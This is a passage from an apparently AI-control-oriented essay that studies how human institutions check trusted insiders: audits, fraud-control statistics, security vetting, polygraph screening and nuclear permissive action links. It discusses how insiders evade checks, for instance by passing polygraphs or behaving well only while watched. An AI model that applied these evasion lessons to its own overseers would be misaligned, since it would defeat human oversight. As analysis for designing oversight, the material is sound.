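Surprise audits give employees less time to conceal evidence and, as Santos-Grueiro's bound implies, less opportunity to behave well only for the auditor. Unlike a test of behaviour, an audit also lets the auditor inspect what an employee did on earlier days, when nobody was watching.

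That advantage depends on checking enough records. John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, hid losses behind false option deals. O'Donovan (2004), in *Traders Behaving Badly*, reports that a 1999 internal audit checked no confirmations for Rusnak's deals. A 2001 audit checked one of the 63 option deals then outstanding, about half of which were false. If checking a false deal would always have revealed it, checking one deal at random gave a roughly even chance of exposing Rusnak, and checking five would have raised the chance to about 97%. A back-office supervisor eventually noticed two trades that lacked outside confirmation.

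### What 2,402 investigated frauds can show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly collects details of fraud cases its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the median time to detection was 12 months. For each of 18 controls, the study compares organisations that had the control at the time of the fraud with those that did not.

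| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
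| Job rotation or mandatory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| External audit of internal controls | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Each of the 18 controls was associated with lower losses, and all but one, employee support programmes, with shorter schemes. Separation of duties is not on the list. ACFE reports a median loss of $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused to take holidays. That fits the theory behind compulsory leave, although a long fraud also gives colleagues more time to notice that someone never takes a holiday.

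These comparisons do not prove that the controls caused the difference. The study includes only detected frauds that an examiner reported. Suppose a firm would detect five frauds of $150,000 with or without surprise audits, and the audits also uncover six frauds of $20,000 that nobody would otherwise have found. The median loss is then $150,000 without the audits and $20,000 with them, although the large frauds cost the same in both cases. The comparisons can also understate a control's benefit, because a fraud that the control prevents never enters the data.

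Organisations with these controls may also differ in other ways. Having a code of conduct is associated with a 50% lower median loss, the same reduction as for surprise audits. Since a code is just a document, it is a less likely cause of that difference than bad management in several respects among the 12% of victims without one. Size probably explains less. Only 8% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had job rotation or mandatory leave, against 32% of larger ones, but the median loss was $126,000 in those small organisations and $123,000 in organisations with at least 10,000 employees. ACFE writes at one point that the average control "reduced fraud losses by more than one-third", which is a stronger claim than its method supports.

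A randomised experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, published in 2007 as *Monitoring Corruption*, provides better evidence that checks can reduce theft. Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. A randomly chosen group of villages learned in advance that auditors would come. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the villages' accounts. Unexplained spending was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

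The villages that faced an audit were chosen at random, so differences in how well they were run cannot easily explain the result. However, officials in the audited villages gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a favour that auditors were less likely to punish. The experiment tested the threat of an audit on public works, so it does not estimate how much a bank would save by separating trading from settlement.

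### People who can overrule the controls

ACFE also asked examiners to name the main weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. Someone overrides a control by setting it aside, for example by telling the cashier to pay now and promising the paperwork later. Examiners make these judgements after the fraud, when a missing control is easy to see, so the percentages are rough. Still, these figures suggest that adding controls would not prevent a good part of the fraud, because in about one case in five the control already existed and was overridden.

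The median loss was $50,000 when an ordinary employee committed the fraud and $475,000 when an owner or executive did. More frequent overrides of controls do not seem to explain the gap, since examiners named override as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every level. Executives can reach larger sums, and frauds by owners took the longest to detect. For owners and executives, examiners also blamed a poor example set by leadership in 20% of cases.

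Separation of duties depends on nobody being able to give orders to everyone involved. In the water company, the cashier and the accountant may have different managers, but both ultimately answer to the chief executive, who can in effect hold two duties that are separate on paper. This gives some support to premise 3 of the argument from trusted humans, since companies do let a few people work under weaker checks than they impose on a cashier. But the size of executives' frauds makes it much less clear that companies should.

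The US Congress tried to strengthen checks on executives with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a public company's management to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine the same controls and give an opinion, with exemptions for smaller and newer companies.

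The section requires executives to state publicly whether the controls work and an outside auditor to test that statement. It does not dictate who may approve an invoice. Under the auditing rules, a company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a misstatement large enough to matter to investors. The auditor does not have to show that the controls would stop every imaginable group of dishonest staff from falsifying the accounts, so the test is closer to Christiano's "plausible story" than to the unlimited standard in premise 1.

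In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed exempting more companies from the requirement to get an auditor's opinion on their financial controls. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, writes that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would be exempt under it, including some that already are.

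A New York Stock Exchange proposal would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants the SEC to reject it (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). The institute has an interest in the outcome, but internal auditors at Barings did identify Leeson's double role about six months before the bank failed.

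## Security clearances and continuing checks on staff

Vetting means investigating people before they get access and continuing to check on them afterwards. It is meant to make dishonest employees rarer, whereas dividing a job between two people limits what a dishonest employee can do. In the formula for *k*-of-*n* rules, vetting is an attempt to lower *p*, the chance that a given key-holder defects. If vetting halves *p*, misuse by one person acting alone becomes half as likely. Under a two-person rule, misuse becomes a quarter as likely, as long as the two holders defect independently.

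The US government vets several million people, and it publishes both its rules and regular figures on how the system is running.

### From job description to decision

According to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, an agency begins vetting by assessing how much damage someone could do by abusing the position. A position is noncritical-sensitive if its holder could do significant or serious damage to national security, critical-sensitive if the damage could be exceptionally grave, and special-sensitive if nobody could put a limit on the damage. Investigators look more deeply into candidates for more sensitive positions.

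After receiving a conditional job offer, the candidate gives fingerprints and fills in a questionnaire about past addresses, employers, foreign travel and close associates. The agency may then make a preliminary decision from the form, the fingerprints and a few quick record searches, and let the person start work while the full investigation continues. About 80% of new staff don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting, based this estimate on incomplete data from agencies.

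Investigators check the answers and may interview the candidate and people who know them well. They write a report, and an adjudicator who took no part in the investigation decides the case.

For a national security post, the adjudicator applies the 13 criteria in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence, who heads clearance policy as Security Executive Agent. The first criterion is allegiance to the United States. Others include foreign influence, debt, drinking, drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of computers. Many of these concern things that could make a person careless or give someone else a hold over them, and have little to do with disloyalty.

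Very few facts automatically disqualify a candidate (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*). The adjudicator considers how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the candidate was at the time and whether they have changed since. The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

According to the guidelines, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An adjudicator can find reasons to doubt a candidate's loyalty, but finding none does not prove that the candidate is loyal. The official term for a successful applicant is "an acceptable security risk". This fits premise 2 of the argument from trusted humans, that a patient traitor looks loyal.

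A favourable clearance decision makes someone eligible for access to secrets. To get access, the person also needs a sponsoring agency, a job that requires the information and a signed nondisclosure agreement. These requirements limit the damage one mistaken clearance can do.

The guidelines also give some support to Premise 3. Their introduction says that no amount of oversight or procedure can replace the self-discipline and integrity of the individual. The officials who wrote this evidently believed they were relying on people's character, with procedures as a supplement. But they were writing about people the government had already investigated and would keep checking.

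### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Until recently the government reinvestigated cleared staff at intervals of several years. An employee who ran into serious trouble soon after one reinvestigation might not face another for years, and in the meantime the agency depended on the employee or a colleague to report it. Continuous vetting replaces these periodic reviews with automated searches of records, information from the employing agency, and further inquiries after a set time or in response to an event. If a search finds an arrest, for example, the system alerts security staff, who decide whether to pursue it.

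The move from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting has taken years. Congress's audit agency, GAO (2025), found that agencies had only partly carried out the reform. They were still moving from five levels of investigation to three and had not extended continuous vetting to the whole government. In April 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, announced that it would no longer reinvestigate contractors in national security posts. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), they must instead submit a new questionnaire every five years. At the end of June the agency ended periodic reinvestigations for nearly everyone else.

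By then agencies had enrolled the national security workforce in continuous vetting, although the Performance Accountability Council does not expect the full version to reach these staff until fiscal year 2028. Coverage was much less complete in "public trust" posts, where an abuse could damage confidence in the government without endangering national security. Agencies had enrolled about 54% of these staff by mid-2026, up from 27% three quarters earlier, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The target was to enroll all of them by September 2025. Some of the rest may now be subject to neither periodic reinvestigation nor continuous checks. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades.

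Automated searches also create work that only people can do. The backlog of alerts that needed an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the spring quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplemental figures. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported in September that DCSA was having trouble contacting some of the people whose records had set off alerts.

Agencies do not always act on what they learn, either. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that an inspector general found this problem at the US immigration service. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security disputed the report and denied that these employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

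### The Personnel Reliability Program

People who handle American nuclear weapons need a clearance, and under the Personnel Reliability Program a certifying official must also judge them fit for the work and keep reassessing them for as long as they do it. Wellerstein (2018), in *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, quotes the criteria from a 2017 version of the rules, which required staff to be dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient, with emotional stability, sound judgment and "a positive attitude" towards nuclear weapons duty.

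*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) gives the fullest historical account of removals. At that time, candidates had a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel files and an interview. The programme could later decertify them for drug or alcohol abuse, negligence, a serious conviction, contempt for authority, mental, physical or character traits that made them unreliable, or a poor attitude.

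| Year | People in the programme | Decertified that year | Share decertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The annual figures from 1975 to 1990 add up to about 66,000 decertifications. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of them, unreliable traits for 20% and alcohol for about 10%, and there was no category for disloyalty. Abrams attributes most of the fall in the rate to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981, so the decline probably owes more to reduced drug use than to better screening.

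All these people had passed the initial screening. Without later checks, the armed forces would have left many of them in charge of nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that initial screening alone is not enough. The figures cannot show how many unreliable people the programme missed.

The programme removed 1,900 people over the whole of 1990, so the total doesn't support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving with nuclear weapons at any one time. The number serving on a given day depends on how long each person went unnoticed. If the average was six months, about 950 of them would have been serving at once, plus an unknown number whom nobody ever noticed. The group also included people with a poor attitude, so "unstable" is a strong word for all of them.

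Events at the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, show what the programme could miss. About a thousand people there held certification. In January 1989 a young marine killed himself while on guard duty. Over the following year, two technicians from missile submarines, whose job was to help carry out an order to fire, committed murders. Police also arrested a reserve officer, who had once commanded a submarine group at the base, for stabbing two people to death. The programme had certified all four, and recent reviews had found no reason to remove them.

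Some colleagues had seen signs of trouble. The marine had talked for weeks about killing himself. One of the technicians, Shyam Drizpaul, drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. None of the crimes involved a nuclear weapon, and these men would have had to get past other safeguards to launch one.

The Defense Department also described the programme as a peacetime one whose procedures might be impractical in war. Unscreened people might therefore have handled the weapons in a crisis, when a mistake or a betrayal could have done the most harm.

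### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also require a polygraph test, though Walsh and colleagues note that most clearances do not involve one. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the answers are truthful. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines what would happen if 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, took the test.

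The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90. On this index, if an examiner tests one randomly chosen liar and one randomly chosen truthful person, the liar produces the more suspicious result 90% of the time. The agency must still decide how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails. If it sets the threshold to catch 80% of the spies, about 16% of loyal employees fail as well:

$$0.80 \times 10 = 8 \text{ spies}, \qquad 0.16 \times 9{,}990 \approx 1{,}598 \text{ loyal employees}.$$

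The chance that someone who fails is a spy is therefore

$$\frac{8}{8 + 1{,}598} \approx 0.005,$$

or one in 200.

The 16% false-alarm rate reflects the committee's assumption that the scores of liars and truthful people form two bell curves of equal width. An index of 0.90 puts the centres of the curves about 1.81 standard deviations apart. A threshold that 80% of liars exceed lies 0.84 standard deviations below the liars' average, and so 0.97 above the average for truthful people. About 16.6% of truthful people exceed it, which would produce roughly 1,660 false alarms, close to the committee's 1,598.

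An agency that finds this number intolerable can demand a much more suspicious result before it fails anyone.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the stricter requirement for failure, the test passes more than 1,500 loyal people it would otherwise have failed, but it also passes eight of the ten spies. This version of the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, whereas an agency that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

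Spies are so rare in this example that even a fairly small error rate among loyal staff produces far more false alarms than correct detections. If police gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones would fail at the lower threshold, so five out of six people who failed would be guilty. If only one employee in 100,000 were a spy, about 20,000 loyal people would fail for each spy caught.

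Real polygraph screening probably does worse than the example. In all 57 studies the committee drew on, examiners asked about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It's easier to judge whether someone is lying about taking a particular file yesterday than about ever having revealed anything classified. A spy may also learn to control the responses the machine measures, and the committee thought serious adversaries had the motive and the means to do so.

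A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If the agency retested the 1,606 people who failed, using a different method with the same error rates, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail again, so roughly one in forty of those who failed twice would be a spy. Repeating the polygraph would help less, since an honest person who was anxious during the first test may well be anxious during the second. Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph.

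It recommended that agencies, if they used a screening test at all, treat a failed one only as a reason to investigate further. The clearance guidelines now forbid adverse action based solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph. In 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using the test to screen employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

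The National Research Council thought it plausible that fear of the polygraph deters some potential spies and prompts others to confess, even when the threshold is set so that almost nobody fails the test. That effect depends on people believing the test works, and the same belief may lead managers to relax other precautions.

The arithmetic applies to any screen of similar accuracy, whether it relies on a machine, a questionnaire or a manager's instinct.

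### Passing while spying

Aldrich Ames had worked for the Central Intelligence Agency for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan cite his tests as proof that even thorough, continuing monitoring can miss an insider.

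Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, looked like a loyal officer on the polygraph, and he knew exactly when he had to appear loyal, for a few hours at a time. Continuous vetting, like an audit, also covers the time between tests, because bank and police records keep accumulating. But it may find little on a spy who keeps his payments out of those records, or who acts from conviction and takes no money.

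An investigation when the agency hired Ames in the 1960s could not have uncovered espionage that began in 1985. At best, it could have found a weakness that made him more likely to spy, and many loyal officers would have had the same weakness.

### Warning signs that nobody acted on

Unlike Ames, Nidal Hasan hardly tried to hide his disloyalty. Hasan, a US Army major and psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas on 5 November 2009. For years before the attack, he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led counterterrorism task force in San Diego had also obtained emails between him and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

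Bunn and Sagan trace the failure largely to incentives and record-keeping. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim colleague for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to move from Walter Reed, an army hospital, to Fort Hood, so his superiors could get rid of the problem by saying nothing. Soldiers say a poor performer has been "packaged for export" when he is given a good review so that another unit will take him.

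The detailed notes on Hasan stayed at his local post, and army practice was to destroy them when he left. The evaluations that went with him were all positive, even though he did his job very badly. When the San Diego task force asked for an investigation, its counterpart in Washington read those evaluations and concluded that the emails were research. Nobody there interviewed Hasan or his colleagues, and each office thought the other was still monitoring his messages.

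Many people had already noticed the problem, so better detection would not have helped much. The Army gave them no easy way to act on what they saw and no reason to do so.

Workers may not report warning signs in a colleague. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants, where he had unescorted access, though not to the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned some of them to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those colleagues did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

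Many other insiders have also shown warning signs. Bunn and Sagan mention a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. In its 2026 survey of fraud cases, ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Neither figure measures how many honest employees show the same signs. If a fifth of honest staff do, and one employee in a hundred is a fraudster, a manager who reported everyone with a sign would be wrong about 24 times out of 25. This helps to explain why managers hesitate over signs less blatant than Hasan's.

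### What background checks on fraudsters can show

ACFE also asked whether employers had run background checks on the fraudsters before hiring them. In 64% of cases they had, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. Slightly more than half of all the fraudsters had therefore passed a check, 36% had never had one, and about 8% were hired even though a check had found something.

The survey can't show how much fraud background checks prevent, because it covers only people who got the job and then committed fraud. If every employer rejected every applicant whose check raised a concern, all the checked fraudsters in the survey would have had clean results, whether the checks had kept out one would-be thief or ten thousand. As with the other controls ACFE studied, the data exclude any frauds the checks prevented, including those by people who didn't apply because they expected a check.

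The 12% of checks that did raise a concern are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If checks on honest employees also raised concerns 12% of the time, a concern did not help predict who would commit fraud. If the figure for honest employees was only 2%, employees hired despite a concern were nearly seven times as likely as others to commit fraud. Finding out which is closer to the truth would require records on honest employees, and measuring how much fraud the checks prevent would require comparing similar employers, or similar jobs, with and without them.

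The checks were often limited. Employers had checked criminal records for half the fraudsters and employment history for 52%, but had contacted references for only 32% and looked at credit records for 20%. A clean result often showed little more than that the applicant had no convictions and had held the jobs on the application.

Length of service is better evidence of what a check at hiring can miss. Only 10% of the fraudsters had been with their employer for less than a year, while 44% had been there for more than five. Some may have joined intending to steal and waited for an opportunity. Others probably changed because they fell into debt, grew resentful or noticed that nobody was watching. Median losses rose from $50,000 for fraudsters in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years' service, perhaps because employers gave those who had served longer more access and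 watched them less.

Vetting probably makes defection less likely. It keeps out some people with a record of dishonesty, and the nuclear programme's removals show that later checks can move thousands of people out of sensitive work when they become unreliable. But no one has measured the effect of vetting on betrayal, and a clearance cannot certify that its holder is loyal, will still be loyal in ten years, or would resist a threat to their family. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Bunn and Sagan advise managers to guard against insider theft even when they believe all their staff are trustworthy.

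## How nuclear weapons are protected from their own custodians

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it orders their use and never to work otherwise. These requirements conflict, because almost any device that blocks an unauthorised detonation can also malfunction and block an authorised one. If a weapon has three such devices and each jams once in a thousand uses, about three in a thousand authorised detonations will fail.

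*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how American engineers developed nuclear surety measures, sometimes over the objections of the armed services. Stevens worked on these measures at Sandia for three decades, so he gives the engineers' side.

In the late 1950s the United States relied mainly on guards to protect its nuclear weapons. An Air Force study group examined a new missile warhead in January 1958 and recorded that anyone who understood its circuits could detonate it if they had a little equipment, a little time and the intent. The group added that every other warhead it had investigated had the same weakness, and that physical security was therefore the main deterrent. But guards mostly keep out strangers, and the people most likely to have the knowledge, equipment and time were the warhead's own custodians.

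Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, didn't want to depend on guards. He had Stevens put two switches into the warhead's arming circuit that would close only when they sensed a missile's motion in flight. An Army officer objected that switches triggered by re-entry might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment. Sandia reversed the switches so that they responded to the launch instead, but the Army never accepted the need for them. Peurifoy was worried mainly about careless troops rather than traitors. The director of another weapons laboratory had seen a technician poking at a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently without permission.

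### Estimating the risk of something that had never happened

Later that year, Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, studied the problem of deliberate acts. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) covered both equipment failures and what people with legitimate access might do. Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, worked with Iklé on the motives of disturbed servicemen, and Albert Madansky, a statistician, worked on the probabilities.

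No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident or without orders. The leading statistician Ronald Fisher thought that nobody could judge the probability of a nuclear bomb accident until one occurred, according to Goldman, in *Bayes’ Gift*. Madansky assumed instead that the probability was very small but not exactly zero, and drew on a list of major accidents involving unarmed weapons. If $p$ is the chance of a detonation on each opportunity and there are $N$ independent opportunities, then

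$$P(\text{at least one detonation}) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Goldman illustrates the reasoning with a one-in-a-million chance of a detonation per opportunity. Over five years with 10,000 opportunities, the probability of at least one detonation is about 1%. A clean record does little to rule out a much higher risk. If the true chance were one in 10,000, there would still be a 37% chance of no detonation in 10,000 opportunities, and a 63% chance of at least one in the next 10,000.

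The formula fits accidents better than betrayals, because a saboteur can wait for a good opportunity. It still roughly shows why a government with many custodians can't ignore very rare behaviour. The Personnel Reliability Program covered 119,625 people in 1975. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying to set off a weapon in a given year, there would be an attempt about every eight years on average. Nobody knows whether that rate is right, and we can't infer from the absence of unauthorized detonations how many people considered it.

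Iklé recommended putting locks on the weapons, using sensors like Peurifoy's more widely, and always having two people in charge of critical controls. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces his recollection that General Curtis LeMay ordered the Air Force to carry out all of Iklé's recommendations. The locks can't have been installed quickly, since President Kennedy was still deciding in 1962 whether to buy them for weapons in Europe. Stevens credits Iklé's work with helping to establish the screening programme for nuclear personnel, and with what may have been the first proposal to seal a lock inside a warhead.

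### From guards to coded locks

The weakness of relying on guards was most obvious at NATO bases in Europe, where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an account of weapons scientist Harold Agnew's visit to a German airfield where the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When Agnew asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

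Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, an October 1961 review by the American weapons laboratories, distinguished between equipment that fails by itself, equipment that fails because of fire or shock, human mistakes, and deliberate unauthorised acts. The two-person rule, seals on critical switches and procedures for confirming orders were already in place to guard against mistakes. The review warned that these measures were not necessarily as effective against someone who wanted the weapon to explode. For example, a wire seal reminds a careful technician not to touch a switch, but a saboteur can break it.

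The laboratories' list of possible offenders went well beyond the mentally ill. A crew might fire because it had misread local intelligence or mistaken a nearby nuclear accident for an attack. Officers in either situation might be loyal and believe they were doing their duty. An enemy agent might sabotage a weapon, or an ally's forces might take one over.

The laboratories recommended that weapons contain coded switches that a distant commander could operate. They also saw a danger that an enemy, or a subversive within the command system, might find a way to use the switches to disable a large part of the arsenal at once. But they thought safeguards could also improve readiness, because a government that trusts its safeguards can leave more weapons ready for use.

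Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the options in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which is attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims for what he called a permissive link, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

1. protecting the weapons from a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
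3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. making the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought existing measures had achieved the first aim at least in part. The fourth could not be achieved without a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. *Nuclear Command and Control* infers from the list that a deranged officer was the main worry, but Wiesner ranked the aims by difficulty, so their order is poor evidence of what worried him most.

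The lock he described, now called a permissive action link, prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere. For longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs, Wiesner proposed an electromechanical lock that would open only when it received a preset number. As a temporary measure, some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if anyone forced the safes open.

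Whom the lock could stop depended on who had the number that opened it. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the number, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer had it, the lock would stop an allied pilot from using the bomb but not the officer himself. If only a distant headquarters had it, everyone at the base would need headquarters to supply it, and a broken radio link could prevent them from carrying out a genuine order.

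On 6 June Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, choosing the broadest of Wiesner's five options. It committed the government to buying locks for every American weapon sent or due to go to NATO commands, including those in American hands and not just those assigned to allied forces. Kennedy made this decision four months before the Cuban missile crisis began, although *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to the crisis.

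Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had pressed for such devices since 1960, when it asked Agnew and another weapons scientist, John Foster, to look into them. The committee supported Kennedy's decision but worried about fitting locks to every system before anyone had experience with them. The order left out many weapons based in the United States. In August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to lock the Minuteman long-range missiles, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

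Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force eventually installed the locks but set their codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, crews could have ignored the locks for years, and the president's control over the missiles still depended on the crews' obedience, much as before.

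A weapon's lock also has to stay secure during maintenance. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that technicians who opened a weapon to change its power supply might learn its code, so designers could not give every weapon the same one. The president needed to be able to release many different codes with a single order, but a technician who learned one code must not be able to work out the others. Early locks used four-digit codes. Someone entering a new code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so designers later added mechanisms that disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

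### Authorisation, environment and intent

American designers eventually combined the coded lock and the flight sensor with a deliberate act by the crew. Under the resulting rule, a warhead should detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorised its use, the weapon has sensed the right physical environment, and the officer in command has unambiguously signalled the intent to use it.

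The environmental condition varies with the weapon. A missile warhead may need to go through weightlessness, while an artillery shell must undergo an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. Soldiers carried demolition charges to their targets, which gave sensors nothing distinctive to detect, so designers relied on a special container instead. A bomber crew may enter a code to signal intent, while missile officers turn their keys.

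| Condition | Insider it stops | Insider it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A crew, or a whole base, that decides to fire without the code | Someone who has the code and access to the weapon |
| Environment | A technician who mishandles a warhead or tries to set it off in storage | A crew that launches or drops the weapon in the normal way |
| Intent | A headquarters that has released the codes but has no willing crew | A crew that wants to fire and has the codes |

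The coded lock guards against conspiracies that a two-person rule cannot stop. Two missile officers who conspire can turn both keys, and a rule requiring more people can be defeated by a larger conspiracy. But if nobody at the base has the code, conspirators there would have to recruit someone at headquarters or defeat the lock itself, however many of them there were.

None of the three conditions is foolproof. The 1958 study group's expert saboteur might still bypass a flight sensor, though doing so would take more skill and time. The conditions also only guard against detonation, and did not stop the Air Force from mistakenly flying six live warheads across the country in 2007.

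### Britain relies on its officers

Britain considered similar locks. The World Socialist Web Site (2007) quotes extracts from the government's papers, held at the National Archives, that the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast in November 2007. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser, told the defence secretary, Denis Healey, that the government had to be certain its weapons were under "some form of 'ironclad' control". The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy their orders in difficult circumstances. Officials later rejected the locks as unnecessary.

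The broadcast version of the navy's sentence has a gap in the middle, so it may omit a qualification. In the remaining words, the navy objects to what a lock would imply about its officers, but this doesn't show that wounded pride decided the matter. There was also a practical reason to object. A submarine's main purpose is to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed the government at home, and a code held only in London might be lost in the same attack.

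Hurt feelings were also a poor reason to reject the lock. Hume's maxim implies that a rule for everyone who may ever command a submarine is not an accusation against the present captain. Four years earlier, Kennedy had put locks on weapons held by his own forces, even though Wiesner's options would have let him treat only the allies as a risk.

On British submarines, the officers keep the material needed to arm the missiles in safes, along with a letter in which the prime minister says what to do if the government no longer exists. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the officers can fire if they agree to. The missiles have no permissive action links and need no code from outside the navy's chain of command, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident*. The Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs had no coded locks either. *Newsnight* reported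 that crews armed them with a key like one for a bicycle lock until the air force retired the last of these bombs in 1998.

The Ministry of Defence defended its safeguards after the BBC broadcast (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). By then Britain differed from the United States, Russia and France, which all required a code from the head of government. The contrast with the United States was recent, because the US had only decided in 1994 to put coded controls on its missile submarines.

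A rule that requires officers to act together, like Britain's, assumes that one or more may be disloyal but never enough of them to launch. The American lock is meant to hold even if the entire crew defects. Experience can't show whether Britain's looser safeguard is adequate because, as Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record*, no country has ever had an unauthorised launch, with or without the locks.

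The same arrangement gives British officers some room to refuse. Acton (2007), a physicist who studies nuclear policy, heard senior naval figures suggest that a commander might use his own judgement even if the prime minister's letter told him to retaliate. Requiring a code from London could not prevent such a refusal, because a code cannot force an officer to fire.

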